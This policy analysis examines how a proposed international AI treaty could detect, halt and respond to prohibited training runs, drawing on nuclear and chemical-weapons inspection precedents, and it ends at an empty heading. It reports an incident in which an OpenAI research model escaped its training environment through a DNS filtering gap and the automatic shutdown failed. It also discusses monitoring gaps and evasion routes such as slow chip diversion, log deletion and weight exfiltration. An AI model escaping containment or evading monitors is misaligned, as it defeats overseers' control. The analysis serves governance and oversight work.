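Critics thought 24 days was far too long. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasted it with the "anytime/anywhere" access that experts from both American parties had called for. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* reported that the 24 days began only after the IAEA had raised its concerns with Iran, in an exchange that had no time limit and let Iran dispute the source of the intelligence. The 78 days also included the deal's general dispute procedure. INSS, an Israeli research institute, noted that only the IAEA could start the process and that the agency, Iran or the other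 powers could each derail it.

Delay does less damage when the evidence lasts. Inspectors took samples at a warehouse in Tehran in early 2019, months after Israel had publicly identified it, and still found particles of uranium. A training run leaves no comparable evidence, because its operator can delete the logs and wipe the chips. A gap in the logs would be suspicious, though, and an electricity company may still have records of the power used. A 24-day delay would therefore be worse for AI inspectors than it was for the IAEA, even if training runs took as long as enriching uranium.

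### Establishing the facts and reaching a finding

Chemical inspectors have 84 hours on site, unless the host agrees to more. They must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base, a draft final report within 20 days of the inspection and the final version within 30.

A test-ban inspection can last 60 days and can be extended by another 70. Up to 40 inspectors, or more if they need to drill, may search as much as 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an underground explosion, such as aftershocks and radioactive gases that seep out over weeks. The explosion is over before they arrive, so they can only prove that it happened. An AI treaty could allow a similarly slow investigation of a training run that has already finished, but not of one that is still going.

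MIRI's drafts set no time limit on the inspection or the report. They also don't specify how much inspectors may see, beyond asking inspectors to protect the host's sensitive information. Copying the chemical treaty's "managed access" rules would cause trouble, because they let a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant. Computers are usually incidental in a chemical plant, but they are the main evidence in an AI data centre. An AI treaty would therefore need to specify in advance which logs and measurements a host may never withhold.

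None of the three multilateral texts sets a deadline for the council to reach a conclusion. The chemical treaty's council reviews the final report on receipt but can then deliberate indefinitely. The test ban's council may ask a state to put things right "within a specified time" (CTBTO, 2023) but has no time limit of its own. The Iran deal had a partial substitute for a finding. In the resolution endorsing the deal, the UN Security Council asked the head of the IAEA to report serious concerns to it at any time, without waiting for the deal's members to agree.

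In the book's draft, a majority of the council can find a violation and demand extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The paper's draft requires consensus for every decision to act, so the council could find against the United States or China only if the accused country voted in favor. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". That is plausible for a dispute involving a third country, but hardly plausible when the suspect is one of the council's two members.

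The paper partly makes up for this by having both governments check each other independently. Its technical body must pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, and each government runs its own verification through its intelligence services. In practice, each would reach its own verdict, much as the leader does in Gan's model. This could be faster than any committee, but it offers little protection against a mistake like Zambia's.

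Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines in hours and days will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they take "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that range up to military strikes. But the ruling has no deadline, so a state can't know how long it would have to wait.

#### What happens if nobody acts

When a decision-maker may be slow or divided, the rule for what applies until it decides matters about as much as the deadline. Under both drafts, the head of the treaty's staff can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

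A majority can keep an emergency limit in place under the book's draft, but either superpower can let it lapse under the paper's draft. The paper's draft also gives each superpower a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and it doesn't clearly rule out using that veto before the 30 days are up.

The two versions also treat requests to train a model differently. Under the book's draft, a state reports any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and may proceed if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days. The agency can extend this deadline, but it has to say so. Overworked staff could therefore let a risky run go ahead by missing the deadline. The paper's draft removes this danger by requiring written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

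### The shortest path from suspicion to finding

MIRI's drafts set firm limits for only two steps, five days for the explanation and one day for access. To estimate the length of the whole process, the table below uses limits from elsewhere for the other steps. The 24 hours for each council vote come from the book's rule on technical changes, and the 84 hours for the inspection and 72 hours for the report come from the chemical treaty. The estimate excludes inspectors' travel time home.

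| Step | Time allowed | Total if the accuser asks first | Total if it requests an inspection at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 5 days | 5 days | – |
| Vote to inspect | 1 day (assumed) | 6 days | 1 day |
| Access | 1 day | 7 days | 2 days |
| Inspection | 3.5 days (assumed) | 10.5 days | 5.5 days |
| First report | 3 days (assumed) | 13.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Vote on the finding | 1 day (assumed) | 14.5 days | 9.5 days |

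Even the longer route is about eight times as fast as the best-timed complaint under the ozone treaty. Under the slower assumptions about training, a prohibited run on 1,000 H100s would take 29 days, so either route would finish with at least two weeks to spare. Under the faster assumptions, the run would take 12 days, and only the direct route would finish in time. A run on 10,000 chips would end before the inspectors finished their work on either route.

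These totals count from when a state becomes suspicious, which may be long after the run began. They also assume that the accused cooperates and the council votes promptly. However, inspectors who arrived during a prohibited run might identify it within hours. If the council could act on a phone call from the site, the direct route might take two or three days, although this would leave the accused very little time to explain.

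### How the deadlines have worked in practice

No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, so its 12-hour and 108-hour limits remain untested. The United States and Cuba have accused each other of violations, but no challenge inspection followed. Some officials and analysts worried that the power to request one would lose its credibility, and therefore its deterrent effect, if no state ever used it.

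Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. According to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma on 7 April 2018, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500. Greengarden called a challenge inspection there "uncharted territory". The treaty's organisation instead sent a fact-finding mission, which reached Damascus a week after the attack and first entered a site in Douma a week later. The mission's final report came in March 2019. Another team from the organisation identified the Syrian air force as responsible in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack.

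States may avoid requesting challenge inspections because a request is a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, while the accused looks innocent and may request an inspection in return. Shorter deadlines wouldn't remove these reasons, which have little to do with timing.

A state that resists can delay inspections for months, as Iran did in 2020. In January the IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran questioned the legal basis of the request and the intelligence behind it, and let inspectors in only after reaching an agreement with the agency in late August. The 24-day procedure played no part. By then the procedure had also lost its built-in majority. After withdrawing from the deal, the United States took no further part in its meetings, according to EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement*, which left the Europeans with four of the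 five votes they needed.

Inspectors' access shrank further in 2021. The EU's *Declaration by the High Representative on Behalf of the E.U.* warned that Iran's decision to curtail inspections would deprive the IAEA of an essential part of its knowledge of Iran's nuclear activities. A temporary arrangement preserved the necessary monitoring for up to three months. Deadlines for access do little once the inspected state has decided that the wider agreement is over.

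In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of suspected plutonium sites in North Korea, based on intelligence from member states. North Korea refused and within weeks announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors have tried out the test ban's timetable only in exercises. In the largest, in 2014, they spent about five weeks in Jordan searching for evidence of a fictional nuclear explosion. They showed that a team could set up a base and use most of the permitted techniques in an unfamiliar place. But the organisers had prepared for four years and shipped in some 150 tonnes of equipment, and the host was friendly. The exercise is good evidence that such an inspection is technically possible, but weak evidence that a team could meet the deadlines after a surprise request.

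Routine inspections have a much better record. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States and Russia carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of START I, a treaty under which they cut their long-range nuclear weapons from 1994. Because both sides expected these visits, a request implied no accusation. This is a reason to have inspectors at AI sites before anyone suspects a breach.

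### Inspectors who are already inside

The test ban treaty provides for a form of continuous monitoring, in which a worldwide network of stations detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. Every party has equal access to the data. According to FAS's *Article IV*, the breadth of this coverage should itself deter states from trying to cheat. A nuclear explosion can be detected from another continent, but AI monitors would have to be on site, because from outside a data centre a training run shows up mainly as electricity use and heat, as does ordinary AI work.

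MIRI's drafts require declared clusters to accept continuous checks on how their chips are used. These may involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work to see whether they get the same result. If no available method gives enough assurance, the operator must turn the chips off.

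Inspectors could cut the detection delay from months to about a day by comparing the logs with actual chip use every evening. Ten thousand H100s provide 240,000 chip-hours a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 on the slower assumptions. A run that used the whole site would therefore leave about a third of the chip-hours it needs unexplained on its first day. A violator that diverted only 1 per cent of the chips would need 292 days to finish the run. Inspectors could easily overlook such a small daily discrepancy, so they would also have to keep a running total.

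Two proposals from 2026 rely heavily on this kind of access. In Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. As Gan describes the pause, both countries declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training happens in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent, which might expose a forbidden project before it starts using chips.

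Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, go further and propose Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could question staff and examine the jobs that use the most computing power. Since most AI companies already log this information, Choussat and Khoja argue that governments could start without inventing anything. They compare their proposal to the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted each other's warheads.

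Whole-Lab Inspection could also detect breaches that counting chips would miss. A company might use AI to automate forbidden research, or train an existing model to do something dangerous, without exceeding its limit on computing power. An inspector who can read the code and training data has a chance of noticing either breach.

#### The price in secrecy, intrusion and staff

Choussat and Khoja argue that letting a rival government's officials read companies' files would reveal little that a determined state couldn't already steal. They say the secrets are already leaking, because researchers change jobs and publish their results, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. This is their reply to the objection that no government would allow such inspections.

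This argument is fair for research ideas but less convincing for weights, since no theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly reported. It also overlooks the difference between stealing some secrets and legally receiving all of them. In Gan's model, a follower initially makes most of its progress by learning from the leader. Inspectors who took home what they had read could speed up a later secret programme, and so shorten the response window they were meant to protect.

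Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft tries to limit this by letting inspectors examine training data and code on site but not take data or storage devices away. These rules would stop bulk copying, but inspectors would still remember what they had seen.

Monitoring on this scale would also intrude on the people who work in AI. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and foreign officials would gain access to some of this material. The book's draft suggests tracking the employment and whereabouts of researchers who used to work in forbidden fields, while the paper's draft mentions only their employment.

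Nobody seems to have published a detailed staffing plan. A rough calculation suggests the number of inspectors needed would be large but manageable. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, so a site with one American and one Chinese inspector always present would need about ten, and 200 such sites would need about 2,000. Many would have to understand AI training well enough to spot a disguised run, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. A treaty that halted much of these researchers' work would free some of them to work as inspectors.

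Choussat and Khoja suggest having AI systems search the companies' records and pass suspicious items to human inspectors, which would save a lot of labour. Inspectors could use either the company's own AI agents or trusted outside systems. The outside systems seem much safer, because a company that wanted to hide something could tamper with its own agents.

Resident inspectors would see nothing at undeclared sites. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the chips each country had declared, then checking satellite images and electricity use. This might take weeks or months, and a state that found a suspicious building would still need a challenge inspection to get inside. At declared sites, inspectors might notice a prohibited run on its first day, but read-only access would not let them stop it.

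## Ordering a halt before a breach is proved

Even the shortest route from suspicion to finding takes nine and a half days, while 10,000 H100s can finish a prohibited run in three. When a breach cannot be undone, a treaty body therefore has to decide whether to halt the activity through interim measures before it rules on guilt.

A halt preserves the time left to respond, because the run makes no progress while the chips are off. If the operator switches them off on the first day and they stay off, inspectors can take two weeks, or even the three months that the ozone rules allow for a reply.

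Stopping a training run is also fairly easy to reverse. The operator can continue from the last saved copy and loses only time and the use of the chips. Switching off a service is more disruptive, since its customers lose it at once. If the model is already finished, an order to stop training is useless, and the order should instead forbid copying the weights, deleting the logs or removing storage devices.

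Whoever drafts such a power must decide who may order a halt, on what evidence, for how long, and with what review, and who pays if the suspicion was wrong. National courts have long made these choices. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn facts show that irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The restrained party can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice, and the applicant normally has to put up money to cover losses from a wrongful order.

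These rules allow weak evidence to justify a short order but not a long one. An AI treaty could do the same by letting a resident inspector stop suspicious work for a day or two and requiring a panel's approval for anything longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a modest precedent for compensation. If a state abuses its right to request a challenge inspection, the council considers whether that state should pay part of the inspection's cost.

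### Interim orders in international law

The ozone treaty provides only a very weak power to act before a breach is proved. Under the rules published by UNEP, only the Meeting of the Parties can use it, and only while states are pursuing a formal dispute under the Vienna Convention, the ozone treaty's parent agreement. The Meeting can then issue nonbinding "interim call and/or recommendations". The Implementation Committee cannot order a halt. States had never used the formal dispute procedures when Victor studied them in 1996, and they do not seem to have used the Vienna Convention's procedure since.

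The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in Hamburg, can order states to stop an activity that threatens the rights of a party to the dispute or could seriously harm the marine environment, even before the tribunal that will hear the full case has been formed. The judges need only find that the future tribunal would probably have jurisdiction and that the matter is urgent. States must comply promptly, but the Tribunal cannot force them to.

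On 30 July 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Japan from catching southern bluefin tuna under an "experimental fishing programme", on top of its normal quota. The Tribunal ruled 28 days later, on 27 August. The judges said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but they still ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas and to stop experimental fishing unless the others consented or the catch counted towards the quota. The order stayed in force for most of a year, until the arbitrators who took over the case decided that they had no jurisdiction and revoked it.

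Twenty-eight days is fast for an international court, but Japan had promised to end that year's programme by 31 August, so the order came only four days before the fishing was due to stop. The judges partly made up for this by telling Japan to count the experimental catch towards its quota, but nobody could make a similar deduction for a finished AI model.

On 2 March 1999, Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the American authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The next day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that evening. In 2001 the Court ruled that its interim orders are binding and that the United States had violated this one. The case suggests that issuing an order quickly is of little use unless someone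 at the site has already agreed to obey it.

Consent would be a problem in either court if the dispute were about AI. The United States is not a party to the law-of-the-sea convention, and neither it nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. An AI treaty would have to include a clause in which its parties consent to interim orders.

The Aarhus Convention gives people in Europe and Central Asia rights to environmental information, participation and justice. In October 2021 its parties created a "rapid response mechanism" to protect anyone whom a government or company punishes or harasses for using those rights, not to halt projects. They elected Michel Forst as its special rapporteur in June 2022. The rapporteur can ask a government for immediate protection, use diplomatic channels and speak publicly, but cannot compel a government to act.

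A similar officer could help protect whistleblowers under an AI treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers who report hidden chips or forbidden training. A threatened engineer might need help within hours, but the draft treats retaliation as an ordinary violation, which the council has to establish by consensus.

### Making the halt the default

If a halt requires a vote, the suspect or an ally may be able to block it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem with a rule called "snapback". Any participant in the deal could notify the UN Security Council of a significant failure to comply. The old UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

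France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent the notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes on 26 September, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

Snapback worked as designed against a veto, but it was slow to start. Iran first exceeded the deal's uranium limits in July 2019, and the Europeans didn't act until more than six years later, seven weeks before the rule was due to expire. States also disagreed about who could use it. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States claimed to have triggered snapback, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the claim. In 2025, Russia and China called the European notice invalid too. The sanctions also didn't get inspectors back into the bombed sites,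 which were still closed to them more than a year later.

An AI treaty could require a site's chips to stop after an alarm unless the council votes within, say, 48 hours to let them run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council can act only if the United States and China agree, so either country could keep its own suspicious site running by voting no. Halting the chips by default would fix that weakness.

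But the rule would also let an accuser close its rival's data centres and keep them closed by refusing to vote. Under snapback, France or the United Kingdom could likewise have restored the sanctions alone. Such power may be acceptable for sanctions on one country that most of the Council already distrusts, but two superpowers would probably use it against each other. A default halt would therefore need an expiry date, and probably a limit on how often each state could trigger one.

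### Proposals for pausing training

Both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's drafts let the treaty's technical staff pause a declared run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring of that run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the staff consider it safe to continue.

It is clear who can order a pause, but the standard for doing so, "worrisome", is low and vague, and the pause has no maximum length. Neither draft provides compensation or a specific appeal. In the draft from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a state can appeal if the staff take too long to review a planned run, but the text gives no such right when they pause a run. In the paper's draft, the United States or China could presumably use its general veto to lift a pause on its own territory.

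The pause order also misses the hardest cases, because it applies only to medium-sized training that a state has reported in advance. If a state discovers a run above the legal limit, the drafts instead require that state to report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the staff's approval. This would work well if a company had broken the rules without its government's knowledge, but if the government had ordered the run, the same government would be responsible for halting it.

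The rule requiring operators to turn off chips that inspectors cannot check goes further. It reverses the burden of proof, since nobody has to show that the operator did anything wrong. Inspectors or approved devices must also keep confirming that the chips are off. This could be very expensive. Scher and colleagues think remote monitoring is still too easy to bypass, so at first most large sites would need inspectors there permanently or have to shut down.

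The paper's draft, unlike the book's, also mentions remote deactivation, which would let the council disable chips when it could not verify compliance. The technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might take only months. They think adapting existing chips could take only one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

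Their notes on withdrawal also raise the idea of "mutual killswitches", which would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. A permanent shutdown is a poor interim measure because a mistake would destroy the equipment's value. Another idea in the notes seems better suited to short halts. New chips would need continuing approval from several countries to operate, and would stop when that approval ran out. This would work like snapback, because a state could stop the chips just by withholding its approval.

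Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine several such controls in a proposed Compute Pause Button. The proposal is a system of technical limits on chips, records of who owns them, and laws on making and exporting them, rather than a single switch. It includes caps on total FLOP, licences that chips need in order to run, and hardware that could automatically shut down a cluster above a set size. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these controls to withholding income tax from wages, whereas seizing illegal chips afterwards is more like collecting back taxes.

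The comparison shows that the button would stop everyone from exceeding a general limit, without any accusation, but would not help much in deciding whether to stop one suspicious job at one site. The limit would also have to be fairly low. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals to increase scrutiny of clusters that can perform 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s, and of runs above 10^25 FLOP. On the slower assumptions about training, 10,000 H100s, a tenth of the cluster threshold, could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

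### Halts in 2026

Governments and companies halted advanced AI several times in 2026, and the halts themselves were quick. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order about its two most advanced models at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is dated the same day, so the company publicly agreed to comply within seven hours. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that Anthropic had shut off both models by the following afternoon.

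The order applied only to foreign nationals, but it included those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. An interim order can affect many more users than it targets if the operator cannot separate the forbidden users from the permitted ones.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass one model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them too. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument. Still, an order without reasons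 is hard to challenge, and a rival state would probably ignore one from a treaty body.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributed the decision to a Commerce Department review. The department that ordered the halt therefore also decided when to end it. Releasing the models took more than two weeks, compared with about a day to stop them.

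An incident at OpenAI showed that a training run can continue for hours after an alarm. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

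OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September and kept its public products running, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company would resume training only after checking its repairs and completing further tests, and it decided to restart the affected run from the beginning. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had already slowed its training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from a test environment.

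In November OpenAI described a faster system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The job is also meant to stop automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. The September failure is a reason to test such a system regularly, and a treaty could require inspectors to watch the tests.

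The table compares these halts with the international ones. The times run from the request, order or alarm.

| Halt | Who ordered it | Time until it took effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental tuna fishing, 1999 | International judges | 28 days | Almost a year |
| LaGrand's execution, 1999 | International judges | Order in one day, never obeyed | – |
| UN sanctions relief for Iran, 2025 | Automatic after a notice | 30 days | Still disputed |
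| Anthropic's two models, 2026 | One government department | About a day | 18 days until the order was lifted |
| OpenAI's escaped model, 2026 | OpenAI staff | Almost 3 hours | Permanent for that run |
| OpenAI's research jobs, since November 2026 | OpenAI's central system | Up to 35 seconds | As OpenAI decides |

The fastest halts all took place within one company or one country. OpenAI controls its own computers and can resume whenever it is satisfied. The Commerce Department had legal power over a company with offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States. No such authority exists between states, and a state that stops has to trust that its rivals have not secretly continued and prove to them that its own chips are off. An agreement could partly make up for this by requiring each government to pass a law in advance that obliges data centres to obey the treaty's inspectors. A company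 that refused would then face a domestic penalty, though this would not help if its government told it to refuse.

Even companies in the same country find a joint halt difficult. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that they might struggle to agree. According to TechSpot, Altman's earlier support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government order could protect companies from that kind of claim. OpenAI has since promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but that is far from accepting orders from an international body.

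### How many alarms would be false

If a treaty body can order a halt without proof, it will sometimes halt innocent work. Suppose inspectors test 200 sites every month, and each test of an innocent site has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. Over 2,400 tests a year, they can expect about 24 false alarms. If there is one real breach every five years and the test always catches it, they can expect about 120 false alarms for each true one, so fewer than 1 per cent of alarms will be true.

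The next table varies the assumptions. The last column counts a real breach as one alarm.

| Testing of 200 sites | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, 1% false-alarm rate | 24 | 0.8% |
| Monthly, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 2.4 | 8% |
| Monthly, 1%, with a second independent test after each alarm | 0.24 | 45% |
| Daily, 1% false-alarm rate | 730 | 0.03% |

Catching a three-day run requires daily testing, which multiplies false alarms by thirty. A second test helps a great deal if it does not repeat the first one's mistake. Two meters on the same faulty power supply could both be wrong, and anyone who rechecked Zambia's refrigerant records without going back to the customs data might have double-counted the same mixtures again. For AI, the second test could rerun part of the declared work on separate chips, but it would have to take hours rather than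 days.

Whether to halt on the first alarm depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, C the cost of a needless halt and L the loss that a halt would prevent if the breach is real. A halt is worthwhile on average if

pL > (1 − p)C

With one true alarm in 121, the loss has to be more than 120 times the cost of a halt.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, an hour on each is worth $2.50, and a halt stops the whole site for three days. Each halt would cost $1.8 million in lost computing time, and the 120 needless halts in five years would cost $216 million. Halting on every alarm makes sense if it prevents a breach that would do more harm than that. A secret copy of a model that anyone can already download would probably do less, while a model that helped someone start an epidemic could do vastly more.

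The length of each halt matters as much as the number of alarms. If each halt lasted 19 days, about as long as customers went without Anthropic's models, the same 120 halts would cost nearly $1.4 billion in computing time alone. Inspectors could also stop only the suspicious job, and if that job used a tenth of the chips, a three-day halt would cost $180,000.

Operators may be able to tolerate 24 false alarms a year, since across 200 sites that would interrupt each site about once every eight years. With daily tests and no second check, each site would stop between three and four times a year, and staff would soon treat the alarms as a nuisance. These figures leave out the harm to customers when a halt shuts off a service, which could be much larger than the value of the chips' time. They also assume honest errors, and no false-alarm rate accounts for a state that supplies misleading evidence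 to disrupt a rival.

A weak alarm can therefore justify a short and cheap halt while someone checks. It cannot justify a response that is expensive or permanent.

### Protective Actions

Both of the institute's drafts also allow states to use force. If there is "credible evidence" that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, any party may take Protective Actions, even against a country that never joined. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

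The drafts require the action to be necessary and proportionate, to minimise harm to civilians and to stop once the threat has gone. States may not use it to seize territory, change a government or take resources. They should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. At the start, or as soon as security permits, the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The council reviews the action afterwards.

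Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that governments which understood the danger would be willing to use force anyway. Saying so openly, they argue, should strengthen deterrence and allows the treaty to restrict what those governments do. As precedents they cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They stress that force should be a last resort. The argument has some merit, since a treaty that never mentioned force would not prevent a frightened government from using it.

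But the legal basis is doubtful. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The drafts rely on self-defence, but the Charter's text refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. A treaty cannot override the Charter or remove the rights of states that have not signed the treaty.

Escalation is the most serious practical danger. The parties would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate against it, but China or the United States seems unlikely to keep this promise after a missile has hit one of its data centres. Neither draft exempts nuclear-armed states from attack. A state outside the treaty would not have made the promise.

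States could also use the article as a pretext, because the attacking state judges the evidence itself. "Credible evidence" is hardly a higher standard than the "credible information" that the drafts require for a challenge inspection. The requirement to try sanctions first does not apply in time-sensitive situations, and a training run that takes days will nearly always be time-sensitive. Under the paper's draft, the council later reviews the attack by consensus, so the United States or China could block any criticism of its own strike. The book's draft is better here because a majority of 15 members could condemn the attacker.

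Another clause in the book's draft widens the grounds for force by presuming that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims at superintelligence. A secret training run as large as the one that produced Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, would fall under this clause. A strike would still have to be proportionate, but the attacker would not have to show that the model was dangerous.

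A mistaken air strike also can't be reversed, whereas an operator can restart a training run after a mistaken halt. In the illustrative example, a government that attacked on the first alarm would hit an innocent site more than 99 times in 100. No government would act on a single alarm, but better intelligence can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, and searches afterwards found no stockpiles.

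Force may not achieve its purpose, because bombing a data centre destroys the chips but not a copy of the weights already taken elsewhere. It can also leave inspectors without access, as the strikes on Iran did.

A government would have less reason to consider force if it could demand a quick, temporary halt. The drafts provide for such a halt to declared training, but not clearly to training at a suspected hidden site. A run at a hidden site can therefore continue while inspectors are on their way.

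## Responding after weights have leaked or a model is finished

If inspectors reach a hidden site the day after a prohibited run ends, a halt order comes too late. A response can still limit further copying, keep the owner from using the model, give others time to defend themselves, reduce the owner's advantage, or discourage other governments from trying the same. How much of this is possible depends mostly on where the weights are. Inspectors can try to secure the model if every copy is probably still in one building, but once copies are on the internet, the response has to concentrate on the people who might use them and on their likely targets.

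### A finished model in one building

Inspectors should probably seal a finished model before anyone deletes it. Sealing is reversible, so it does little lasting damage if the accusation is wrong. It also preserves the model as evidence, which inspectors may need to test to find out how dangerous it is.

To seal a model, the operator would stop every program that uses it and encrypt the weights with a key split between the owner and the inspectors, so that neither could decrypt them alone. The drives would then go into a locked room with cameras and tamper-evident seals, both of which the IAEA already uses for nuclear material.

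For models in use, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a looser arrangement, with strong security keeping the weights inside one data centre and inspectors watching that site closely. Limiting the site's outgoing connection would help because the weights are so large. At 10 megabits per second, the site could still send about 200,000 words of text every second, but smuggling out 1.5 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, would take two weeks even using the whole connection. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out.

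The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't list deletion among the council's responses to a violation, although the list is not exhaustive. The treaty lets the agency request copies of models from declared runs, including the finished model. A copy would help the agency recognise the model if it leaked and work out what it could do, but it would also be another copy that thieves could try to steal.

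National regulators have already made companies delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the face-recognition algorithms it had built with users' photos and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Such orders work fairly well inside one country, where a manager who lies under oath can go to prison, but a government that lies to a treaty body takes no comparable risk.

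### Proving that no copy is left

Inspectors can prove that a particular drive is empty by filling it with random data and then reading all of that data back. Nobody can compress random data, so a drive that returns as many bytes as it can hold has no room for anything else. A ten-terabyte drive that writes 250 megabytes per second takes about eleven hours to fill, and inspectors can fill many at once. They would also have to open some drives to check that none can hold more than its label states.

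Inspectors cannot prove they have seen every drive. Records of network traffic would help, since 1.5 terabytes leaving a site is hard to overlook, but at a newly discovered site the suspect kept those records. A claim of deletion is therefore most believable where inspectors were monitoring the site before the run finished, and least believable at a site that had been hidden.

The order would also have to cover any earlier versions the owner saved, any smaller model trained on the finished model's answers, and any of those answers stored as training data for a successor.

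Iraq's experience shows why a violator shouldn't delete anything unsupervised. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons, then spent more than a decade failing to convince others that they were gone. The book's draft bars states from destroying chips without supervision, and it counts even a broken chip as working until the agency certifies its destruction. A treaty could treat weights the same way and give a violator no credit for an unsupervised deletion.

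### What the engineers still know

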